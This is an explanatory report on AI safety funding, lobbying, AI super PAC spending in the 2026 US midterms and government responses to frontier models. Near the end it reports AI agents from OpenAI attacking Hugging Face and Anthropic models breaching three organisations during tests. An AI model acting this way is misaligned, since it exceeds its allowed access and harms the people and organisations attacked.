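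*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 essay for wealthy donors, calculates how much more it costs to give to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group, since those gifts are not tax-deductible, than to a charity. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity cannot deduct the first 0.5% of income, or $25,000. Deducting the other $975,000 saves 35% of it in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. At the same personal cost, a 501(c)(4) would receive only $658,750, and would have to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to be the better choice. But an engineer with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no deduction either way, so giving to the lobbying group costs no more than giving to the charity.

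Institutions have less freedom than individuals to fund 501(c)(4) groups. According to the essay, most private foundations, employers' matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money set aside for charity) cannot give them much. Manifund, a charity that passes donations on to projects, was willing to commit $50,000 to the Center for AI Policy but doubted it could pass on the $400,000 the group hoped for.

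Charities can legally campaign in public. MIRI and PauseAI US are both 501(c)(3)s, and that status allows them to tell people that AI might kill everyone. One reader of the essay said that such charities were also short of money, with the possible exception of MIRI. If so, tax law explains only part of the shortage, because large funders could legally have supported these groups and mostly did not.

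### Why large funders preferred research and fellowships

Some funders were unsure what to lobby for. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy saw no consensus on how to respond to AI, or even on whether speeding up its development would be good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. A funder in that position has good reason to pay for more research.

Besides wasting a grant, a bad lobbying campaign can turn a party against the cause or help pass a flawed law that Congress then leaves in place for decades. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy asked around after it closed and found that few funders opposed advocacy in principle, but many held it to a very high standard. The former employee thought the standard was too high because AI was becoming a partisan issue whether or not safety groups lobbied.

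Large research grants also save grantmakers time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for job applicants, Coefficient Giving staff said they had extended a deadline because too few had applied. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A grantmaker may need as long to investigate a lobbying group that wants $400,000 as a fellowship that can spend $40 million. The shortage of grantmakers therefore favours organisations that are already large, even if nobody prefers them on the merits.

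Some critics suspect a financial motive, because several large donors have invested in AI companies or are close to people who have. But Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has funded groups that want to slow AI down, including the Center for AI Policy.

A funder can shape what advocates say without giving instructions. Grantmakers who sincerely prefer quiet research will choose quiet researchers, and people starting their careers will notice which opinions lead to jobs. In 2016, Open Philanthropy warned of a related danger, that its decisions might come from "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views".

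Grantees who depend on one donor can also lose their funding when that donor changes course. By January 2025, as Republicans were taking over in Washington, Open Philanthropy had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation, according to a post that *Stop donating to AI safety research* cites.

### The main funders and their grants

Five of the main funders differ in how willing they are to pay for politics:

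- Coefficient Giving made 158 AI grants in 2025. The 2026 essay counted three of them as policy work, but a commenter named at least five more, each worth over $1 million. All eight went to charities or to projects that could do little lobbying. It did give $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4), in August 2024.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund has backed the Center for AI Policy, Encode, PauseAI US and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which makes it the most willing of the institutional funders to pay for politics.
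- The Future of Life Institute spends money on its own campaigns and has its own 501(c)(4). It received a very large donation from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, and has funded Encode and PauseAI US.
- Longview Philanthropy lists no grants to any 501(c)(4), though it does not publish most of its grants.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, does not appear to have funded any 501(c)(4).

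The table gives the grants and refusals of 2025 and 2026 for which at least a date and a funder are known.

| Recipient | Work | Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Research fellowship | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Nearly $40 million |
| FAR.AI | Technical research | Several | 2025 | Over $30 million |
| Center for a New American Security, GovAI, Oxford AI Governance Initiative | Policy research | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Over $1 million each |
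| Global Shield | Advice to governments on global catastrophes | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Over $1 million |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Journalism | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Over $1 million |
| RAND, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Unknown |
| Training for Good | Policy fellowship | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Unknown |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying Congress | Open Philanthropy, Longview and others | 2025 | Refused |
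| Encode | State and federal bills | Future of Life Institute | By autumn 2025 | Unknown, but fairly large |
| PauseAI US | Protest and lobbying | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund | By end of 2025 | Unknown |
| A new bipartisan group for AI safeguards and child safety | Lobbying and public education | Anthropic | By 2026 | $20 million |

The amounts come from the essay and its readers, not from the funders' own records. The table leaves out private donors, most of Longview's grants, money for elections and nearly everything from 2026. These gaps probably hide more political money than research money, because donors have more reason to keep political gifts quiet.

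The former employee of the Center for AI Policy guessed that about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million of $800 million a year, went to direct advocacy. The same person put the share between 1% and 15% and the total between $400 million and $2 billion, so the amount could be anywhere from $4 million to $300 million.

*Stop donating to AI safety research* says the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the biggest spender among the safety groups, spent $310,000. Many of the companies included in the industry total wanted contracts or chip exports and did not oppose safety rules. The essay concludes that industry was winning in Congress because the safety side was not fighting back. But Congress dropped the proposed ban on state AI laws twice that year, so money did not always decide the outcome. It may have mattered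 more for a measure requiring chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to rival countries. The Senate passed the measure as part of the defense bill, but the final version omitted it after Nvidia lobbied against it.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants, a short-lived funding programme, and from private donors. Thomas Larsen was its chief executive, and Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had worked on product safety, was its legislative director. The launch team was four volunteers with no political experience. Green-Lowe later took over as executive director and hired lobbyists who had each worked on Capitol Hill for at least a decade.

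CAIP told congressional staff openly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it did not ask for a pause. Its model law, first published in April 2024, would have required:

- private audits of the most advanced models, and a small government office that could block a release if an audit was inadequate;
- shared liability for developers and others who together cause a catastrophe, with a right to sue for groups that had suffered at least $1 billion in damage;
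- security rules for the largest data centres, and reports from wholesalers that sold 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter;
- emergency powers for the government to act against an AI system that was escaping human control.

In April 2025 CAIP rewrote its draft law to appeal to Republicans, making it rely more on private auditors and less on officials. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also combined outside assessors with emergency orders, but its sponsors may not have read CAIP's draft.

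Green-Lowe said CAIP did not seek a pause because of how staff responded in meetings. When CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, they stared blankly and quickly ended the meeting. When it raised mandatory audits, they invited it back to meet more senior people. This conflicts with Soares's claim that officials are often just as willing to hear the real worry. CAIP had held 406 meetings, far more than Soares described, but Green-Lowe admitted that it had not actively studied attitudes to a moratorium. He guessed that American politicians would seriously consider stopping alone only after protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, though a smaller movement might be enough if Britain, the European Union and China had credibly agreed to join.

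CAIP's results are hard to judge, and the former employee said of its impact that "we don't really know". CAIP said three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their bills, but Washington etiquette prevented it from naming them, and none of the bills passed. It was the only listed endorser of a 2024 bill to spend $5 million on customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI's dangers, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour there.

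CAIP had raised money easily in 2024, when some donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund turned it down, as did several smaller donors and MIRI, which has to raise money for its own work. CAIP's funding fell by more than half. It needed about $133,000 a month for its ten staff, and in May 2025 it had about $150,000 left. Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations, and one reader gave $10,000 the day after explaining his reasons online, but CAIP needed far more.

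The Center for AI Policy laid off most of its staff in June and kept only a network for young advocates and a confidential service that reviews draft bills. It said that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000 in all.

The funders gave Green-Lowe only general reasons. Some said they had more promising uses for the money, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that CAIP was a poor investment. Green-Lowe later wrote that Larsen had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and he put most of the blame on funders reading far too much into this.

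The former employee also criticised CAIP for hiring too fast, putting people in jobs that did not suit them and lacking technical expertise. Disagreements over its direction had contributed to two founding members leaving early. Several people familiar with the funders thought these problems, not hostility to advocacy, explained most of the refusals.

Another reader advised small donors against stepping in, because large funders often know damaging things about a group that they cannot say publicly. That is sensible advice for one donor, but if every funder takes the others' refusals as a warning, an organisation can close over a few early doubts before anyone has examined its work closely.

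Green-Lowe had expected Congress to act only after a mass movement or an AI accident, and wanted CAIP to have a plan and contacts ready when either happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, 13 months after the layoffs.

### Green-Lowe's case for moving money to advocacy

During CAIP's last weeks, Green-Lowe began publishing *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-part series arguing that AI safety funders should move money from research into political advocacy. He began with CAIP's own appeal, then explained why good policy ideas do not spread by themselves. A congressional staffer may have less than half an hour a year to think about AI, so somebody has to bring the idea to the office, answer objections and say who else supports it.

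His best-known figure comes from a count of people working on American AI governance. From websites and LinkedIn profiles, he estimated that there were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He left out CAIP's ten staff because they were about to lose their jobs. Counting them as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1 to 1. He also calculated that if researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as good at it as full-time advocates, there would still be nearly three researchers for every advocate. He did not publish the list of names, so outsiders cannot easily check how he classified people.

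Green-Lowe thought this ratio was backwards. He compared researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters, saying that a surveyor helps a great deal on a site with a thousand carpenters but hardly at all on a site with only two. He also described the value of the movement's work as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy.

The second formula supports a shift toward advocacy, but a smaller one than Green-Lowe wanted, since he thought advocates should outnumber researchers. If quality and power each grow in proportion to staff, the current split gives 202.5 × 55.75, or about 11,300. Dividing the same people equally gives 129 × 129, or about 16,700, which is 48% more. If each grows only with the square root of staff, the gain is 22%. The best ratio is one to one in both cases, because the formula multiplies quality by power and a shortage of either lowers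 the result. Green-Lowe's better argument for a larger shift was that the basic research was already finished. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or taken to legislators.

He also answered funders who felt too uncertain to back any law. He estimated that CAIP's proposals would cost industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. Valuing a life at $1 million, he argued that even a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion. That estimate depends almost entirely on the 0.1% figure, which a doubtful funder would dispute. It also assumes that a bad law would not make the catastrophe more likely.

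In the last two parts, Green-Lowe examined the funders. He counted staff at five large AI safety funders by professional background and got the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political advocates. He believed researchers were funding people like themselves. His total for advocates depends on the weights he chose, since only one person clearly qualified and the rest came from partial credit for 15 others. With full credit for all 15, the two groups would be almost equal, though ten of those people had only about a year of political experience. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after deciding against CAIP, and Longview was advertising for a policy expert by June.

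Green-Lowe sent the funders a draft of this criticism a week before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but he said none explained how they judged political work without political experts. One grant manager warned that such public complaints would make those experts harder to recruit. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said grantmakers of any kind are hard to hire, because few qualified people want to do the job full time, part-timers take almost as much effort to assess, and high salaries at a charity invite suspicion of self-dealing. Green-Lowe suggested hiring experienced grantmakers from ordinary foundations and leaving technical questions to part-time advisers.

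Green-Lowe also wanted funders to score applications by written criteria, such as how many meetings a group had held with politicians and how many of its edits had got into bills. He had written that nobody could tell whether a grant had worked until AI either did or did not end civilisation, but after a reader objected, he accepted that funders could measure progress sooner. However, groups can easily inflate a count of meetings, and congressional offices often want to keep the most valuable edits secret.

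Funders and advocates also disagree about whether money or people are scarcer. Some say there are too few advocates whom funders can trust not to do damage. But one reader of *Stop donating to AI safety research*, who had five or six years of lobbying experience and good contacts in the British government, found only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in months of searching. More than ten fellowships trained AI safety researchers in 2025, but none trained people specifically for advocacy, which could explain a shortage of experienced lobbyists.

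### New legal forms, names and audiences

MIRI made the largest change of direction while keeping its legal form. Public communication is a normal part of a charity's work, so MIRI could move from mathematics to persuading the public without its donors losing their tax deductions.

Groups that wanted to lobby more opened a second organisation. The Center for AI Safety runs its research and education as a charity and lobbies through an Action Fund, which works on export controls, misuse of AI and international cooperation. CAIP, a lobbying organisation, tried to add a charity. It estimated that 40% of its work would qualify as charitable and applied to set up a 501(c)(3), but the tax authorities had not approved it by May 2025. The delay held up money that a private donor had promised the new charity and that CAIP badly needed.

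Encode Justice shortened its name to Encode, which may be easier to introduce in a Republican office, where "justice" can sound like a left-wing cause. Leicht's warning about new labels on old agendas applies less to Encode than to a group with only one audience, because Encode already had a broad programme and works on bills in both Democratic and Republican states.

Leicht had also proposed that a few groups become openly Republican. Humans First Action comes close. It is a conservative, populist 501(c)(4) that wants an "America First approach to the future of AI" and has held town hall meetings in ten cities across six states. Like Bannon, it attacks "billionaire tech executives", so it can reach voters who would distrust a Berkeley research institute. Although the AI Policy Network is bipartisan, it chose a different conservative audience. Mark Beall leads its lobbying. He is a former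 Pentagon official who has discussed superintelligence on Fox News and before the House committee on China.

At the state level, the Secure AI Project co-sponsored California's SB-53 and worked closely with the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act. In autumn 2025, with SB-53 close to passing, it was still seeking funding for 2026 and 2027. It welcomed gifts of any size because many small donors would show broad support. Few groups had results as concrete, so its need to keep fundraising is some of the best evidence that funders were slow to reward political success.

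### How the pause groups paid their way

Elmore hoped to raise $1 million for PauseAI US in 2026, more than twice its planned spending, to hire more people and build a reserve. By late 2025 the group had more than 15 local chapters and had held over 100 meetings with policymakers.

She had been the group's only fundraiser. In 2024 she entered PauseAI US in an annual vote in which effective altruists divide a pot of donations. It ranked well but just missed a share, though some people who had followed the discussion gave separately. She did not enter in 2025, partly because her father was dying and partly because she no longer thought persuading effective altruists was worth her time.

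Elmore says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy refused to explore a pause and gave her reasons that made no sense. She believes it was protecting Anthropic. Uncertainty about a pause, or fear of a political backlash, would explain the refusal equally well. She now prefers many funders, because she thinks charities funded entirely by one or two have less control over their mission.

That independence affects how Elmore speaks. When she attacked effective altruists in a fundraising post, one sympathetic reader warned that she was driving away potential supporters. She answered that such readers were threatening to withhold support unless she told them what they wanted to hear. Another reader thought her anger would attract people tired of the movement's polite professionalism.

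ControlAI asks ordinary people to write to their representatives, and by 2026 it had briefed over 250 lawmakers in four countries. But that year it accepted only donations of $100,000 or more. CAIP had also relied on six-figure donations. A group with a few rich supporters can spend less time on fundraising, but losing one of them does more harm.

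## Election spending on AI safety

Charities may not take sides in elections, so donors who want to change who sits in Congress often use a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

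### How the money is supposed to work

AI companies and executives hoped their spending would influence the AI bills that Congress was developing, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office (2026) reposted. The most direct way to do that is to elect someone who already agrees with them. One new member has little effect on vote counts in a House of 435, but a member who understands AI may write the legislation.

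Deterrence could achieve more for less money, because hundreds of legislators may avoid opposing a donor who they believe ended one colleague's career. Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built a huge reserve, punished candidates who opposed the rules it wanted, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thought Leading the Future was trying to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety".

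Spending can also make candidates who would otherwise ignore AI decide what to say about it, if they expect AI money in their district. That could help safety groups, whose cause voters support but rarely put first. But some candidates will decide that it is safest not to discuss AI.

### Leading the Future and Public First

The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Leading the Future in August 2025 with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former spokesman for Fairshake, run it. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm gave $25 million, Brockman and his wife Anna gave the same amount, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The rest was bank interest. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*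 (2026) shows that the two investors had doubled their gift by March 2026.

The network's own totals are much higher. In April it claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money for its nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors, and some may be pledges. Announcing a large sum helps a group that relies on deterrence, even if the money never arrives.

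Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, lead its Democratic and Republican arms. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Public First's parent organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to disclose donors either. It said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June.

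Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and said it opposed preempting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). The gifts still help Public First Action's election work indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for public education, other donors' money can go to campaigns.

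The table compares the two networks' super PACs, using federal filings compiled in *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a Citation Needed tracker by the writer Molly White. The figures run to late November for Leading the Future and to late October for Public First.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
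| Raised | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.8 million |

Public First only appears to have spent more than it had. Committees report large election expenses within days but most donations monthly or quarterly, so the tracker probably lacked later donations to the group. Public First claims to have spent $63 million, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Both figures are higher than those in the table, presumably because they include other kinds of work.

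Spending on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat, distorts the party split. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, which was all of its spending against Democrats. Excluding that race, Public First spent more than twice as much supporting Republicans as Democrats. Leading the Future also favoured Republicans, by almost two to one.

### New York's 12th district

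Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for an open seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had opposed his original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law. It still campaigned against him, which makes sense if it wanted to warn other legislators.

Leading the Future publicly argued that Bores's views were extreme and that Anthropic had bought him. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send him to Congress, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). Bores had worked for the data company Palantir, which he said he left over its work on immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was a Leading the Future donor. Bores presented himself as the underdog and warned that the attacks would stop other lawmakers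 from regulating AI.

By March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million attacking Bores, and Public First had spent about $600,000 supporting him. Each network then released a poll favorable to its side. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Public First's poll put Bores first with 20% and Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, just behind him. Leading the Future's poll put Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%, both well behind Jack Schlossberg. Prediction markets had Lasher far ahead.

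Lasher won on 23 June and Bores came second. Together the two networks had spent $21.3 million on Bores, more than 40% of everything they spent on primaries that year. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million to help Bores.

The result is weak evidence that Leading the Future beat Bores or that Public First wasted its money. If the prediction markets were right in March, Bores was already likely to lose before most of the advertisements ran. Leading the Future's attacks may have prevented a win that Public First's support had made possible, or the two campaigns may have cancelled out. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat kept a knowledgeable opponent of Leading the Future out of Congress without necessarily gaining the group a vote against regulation.

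The race affected donors. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against attacks on candidates who favour regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected strongly. Ron Conway, an investor and Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Bores later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The donors' behaviour suggests he was right, although as the losing candidate he had reasons to say so.

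### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won seats, with two races still uncalled, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First won 10 out of 17 (59%).

But win rates mostly reflect which candidates a group chooses. In an invented example, if 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates ran in seats their party wins 98% of the time and the other eight ran in even contests, about 43 of the 48 would win even if the network spent nothing. Many of its candidates did run in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

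Seat counts also leave out how much money went to the losing side. On election night, White's *Election results* examined earlier primary spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 seats (91%), but 28% of their money went to the losing side. They did worse in the races where they spent the most.

The riskier candidates that Leading the Future supported did badly in November. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Two House candidates who each received over $500,000, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost. Anger over data centres and a strong year for Democrats explain these losses better than anything the network did. *How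 AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how opposition to data centres helped decide important races.

Public First had similar trouble with Republicans. It spent about $1.6 million in a Florida House district, supporting the Republican Scott Singer and opposing another Republican. In November Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed.

Public First's best results came from primaries and from candidates who already knew the subject. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her North Carolina primary with $1.6 million in help. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California, will also join the House with Public First's support. Their victories, in the same year that Bores lost, are some of the best evidence against the deterrent effect that Leading the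 Future wanted, though they don't show how many other legislators stayed quiet.

Winning candidates may also disappoint the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, wants federal guardrails. The network may still benefit from good relations with dozens of members in safe seats, since opponents can often block or weaken a bill without a majority. Public First has the harder task of finding allies who will help pass one.

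### Many channels or one

By July, Anton Leicht had drawn his own lesson from New York, arguing in *The Flood* that safety money in a few visible groups provokes opponents to spend against it. If donors, staff and policies all belong to one recognisable cluster, its enemies can raise money by pointing at it. He adds that they can often cancel its efforts with a fraction of the funds, because the attention the cluster attracts already hurts it.

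Each of the rival networks wants to prove that its money decides politicians' careers, so when one endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to enter the race and attack that candidate. Leicht says this was already scaring politicians away from AI, and that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand on it. He also thinks the money has diminishing returns. The first donations can help a candidate find a way to talk about AI safety that suits their voters. After that, extra money goes toward winning the election, which is much harder.

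Leicht therefore wants donors to fund many separate organisations. A conservative might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not if that donor has roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to warn about AI but refuse help from groups with ties to AI companies. Leicht would accept open quarrels between safety groups, because he thinks they have not yet found the best policy or the best way to explain it. He sees ARI's advertisements against Trahan's draft as an example of what can happen when the best-funded groups commit to one strategy.

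Leicht himself sets out the case for concentration. In this view, Democrats will drive technology regulation in Congress and cannot win without unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so donors should support one strategy that keeps those allies together. Operatives also told Leicht that the fight over Bores was unavoidable, or at least better than letting Leading the Future gain Fairshake's reputation for ending careers. A dozen small groups would have struggled to spend $13 million supporting one candidate in a few months.

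The New York race only partly fits Leicht's theory. Leading the Future attacked first and had spent three times as much as Public First by March, so the safety spending there was a response to industry spending. Public First exists because of Leading the Future. What happened to Brockman's second gift and Public First's fundraising supports the broader idea that concentrated money creates its own opposition, but industry money is the clearest example.

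Separate organisations seem better suited to persuading candidates from different camps, while a large network can defend a legislator whom industry wants to punish. Donors could pay for both. However, adding organisations would not end the direct contests. Guardrails Alliance, which is separate from Public First, spent more than $1 million against Flint in Montana while Leading the Future was supporting him.

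### Gifts from AI company staff

Employees of AI companies help pay for these campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First's super PACs $1 million in May 2026. Between 8 and 11 June, two weeks before the New York primary, four members of Anthropic's technical staff gave $2.1 million more. Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000 and Nicholas Joseph $250,000. Anthropic staff gave about a quarter of the $12.9 million in the table.

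By contrast, AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee that Anthropic set up in April, can accept only $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Unlike super PACs, it can give directly to candidates, but 200 employees would each have to give the yearly maximum to match Lofgren's single gift.

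Much more money may come from employees of frontier developers, many of whom Leicht expected to become very rich when their companies went public. He found that they disagreed about almost everything, including whether to keep powerful models inside the companies, release them gradually or nationalise the developers. He urged them to announce their interests before the money arrived, because a political group needs time to recruit experienced staff and earn trust in Washington. Otherwise they would have to give to the few groups that already existed, or to opportunists who saw them as easy targets.

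Opponents treat such gifts as proof that safety campaigns serve a company. Vlasto made that charge about Bores, and Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would help its business. Anthropic answers that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should exempt smaller developers. Both accounts can be true, because a company may sincerely want a law that it can also afford to obey more easily than its rivals can.

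The harder problem for safety advocates is that these donors might be reluctant to fund campaigns for a halt to AI development. Anthropic wants independent testing, civil penalties and a way for governments to block dangerous models. It also wants America to stay ahead in AI, and it has not asked Public First to campaign for an end to frontier development. Employees whose wealth is in company shares could lose a great deal from a pause or prohibition, even if they sincerely fear extinction. Groups that depend on such donors may find it easier to campaign for audits than for a halt. Elmore's worry that a charity with one or two funders loses control of its mission applies here too.

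Company staff can also restrain their employers' political spending, as OpenAI's employees did when they objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future. This is one of the clearer cases of insiders influencing a frontier developer's leadership, although it concerned an executive's personal money rather than how the company trains its models. Outsiders could better judge Public First's independence if it campaigned for a rule that Anthropic opposed. Anthropic employees who sold their shares before donating would have less to lose from such a rule and could give more freely to groups that want one.

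## What moved governments in 2026

The behaviour of AI systems best explains when officials acted in 2026. The White House began to reconsider AI risk in the spring because of a new model from Anthropic. This was months before the November election, although the rival super PACs spent their money on the assumption that elections decide AI policy. Advisers had prepared some of the tools that officials used, and public anger made doing nothing riskier, though most of that anger was about data centres.

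### The White House after Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the US government considered it a national security risk. According to Platformer, about 50 companies had preview access, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to raise that to 120. Officials discussed an executive order to create a working group on oversight, and perhaps a formal government review of new models before release, much like the Biden policy that Trump had revoked. Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give CAISI early access to their models.

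The order then stalled. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said future AI systems might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". David Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly played this down, and Hassett later said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy". Officials also disagreed over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should test models. CAISI announced its new testing agreements online, but within days its staff were told, without explanation, to take the page down.

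By summer the US government was deciding case by case how to handle AI models. It forced Anthropic to suspend two models, then asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Sacks warned that America was abandoning Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Investors and executives told Axios they would rather have clear rules.

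Advocates of accommodation can fairly say that the government had a testing body to turn to because CAISI had survived 2025. But the White House had pushed out CAISI's new director that April over his ties to Anthropic, and officials disagreed about whether CAISI should do the testing.

Mythos explains the timing of the change better than the backlash against data centres does. Campaigners can point out that the backlash was already setting Trump against his own voters, but only a month before Platformer described the change, Axios had reported that Trump officials were pressing Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. European governments, which did not answer to American voters, also wanted access to Mythos for their own security tests.

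The administration may also have had a less flattering motive. It was in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and critics feared that it would use control over releases to censor models or extract favours from companies. Such a motive might help explain the administration's treatment of Anthropic, but it explains the request to OpenAI less well.

### Runaway agents and the call to slow down

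After the attack on Hugging Face in July, people who worried about losing control of AI could discuss an incident instead of a forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

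On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

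Other executives disagreed about the essay, as The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* shows. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis supported the essay but said the details still needed work, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed "deliberate pacing". Sacks criticised the proposal and said the AI labs set the technological frontier themselves. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that no company should ask the government for more AI regulation.

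Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but by mid-2025 he was describing technological progress as gradual and manageable. He did not say it might be time to slow down until his own company's agents had attacked another company. Advisers and campaigners had been making their arguments throughout, so the attack explains the timing of his change of mind better than their arguments do.

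Self-interest could also explain some of the executives' support. A company that fears falling behind has reason to welcome a slowdown that binds its rivals, and a company under investigation has reason to look responsible. Senator Josh Hawley had just asked Altman for more details about the attack as part of a formal investigation.

The people who marched on AI companies in March and July had asked each chief executive to promise to stop if the others did. Amodei proposed something similar in his essay, but he called for slowing down rather than stopping. That similarity is the only link between the essay and the marches.

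Campaigners tried to turn the new language into firmer demands. When world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing later in September, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the call but said the situation required "practical solutions". On 28 September its policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. This is narrower than the institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and it applies to work companies are already doing.

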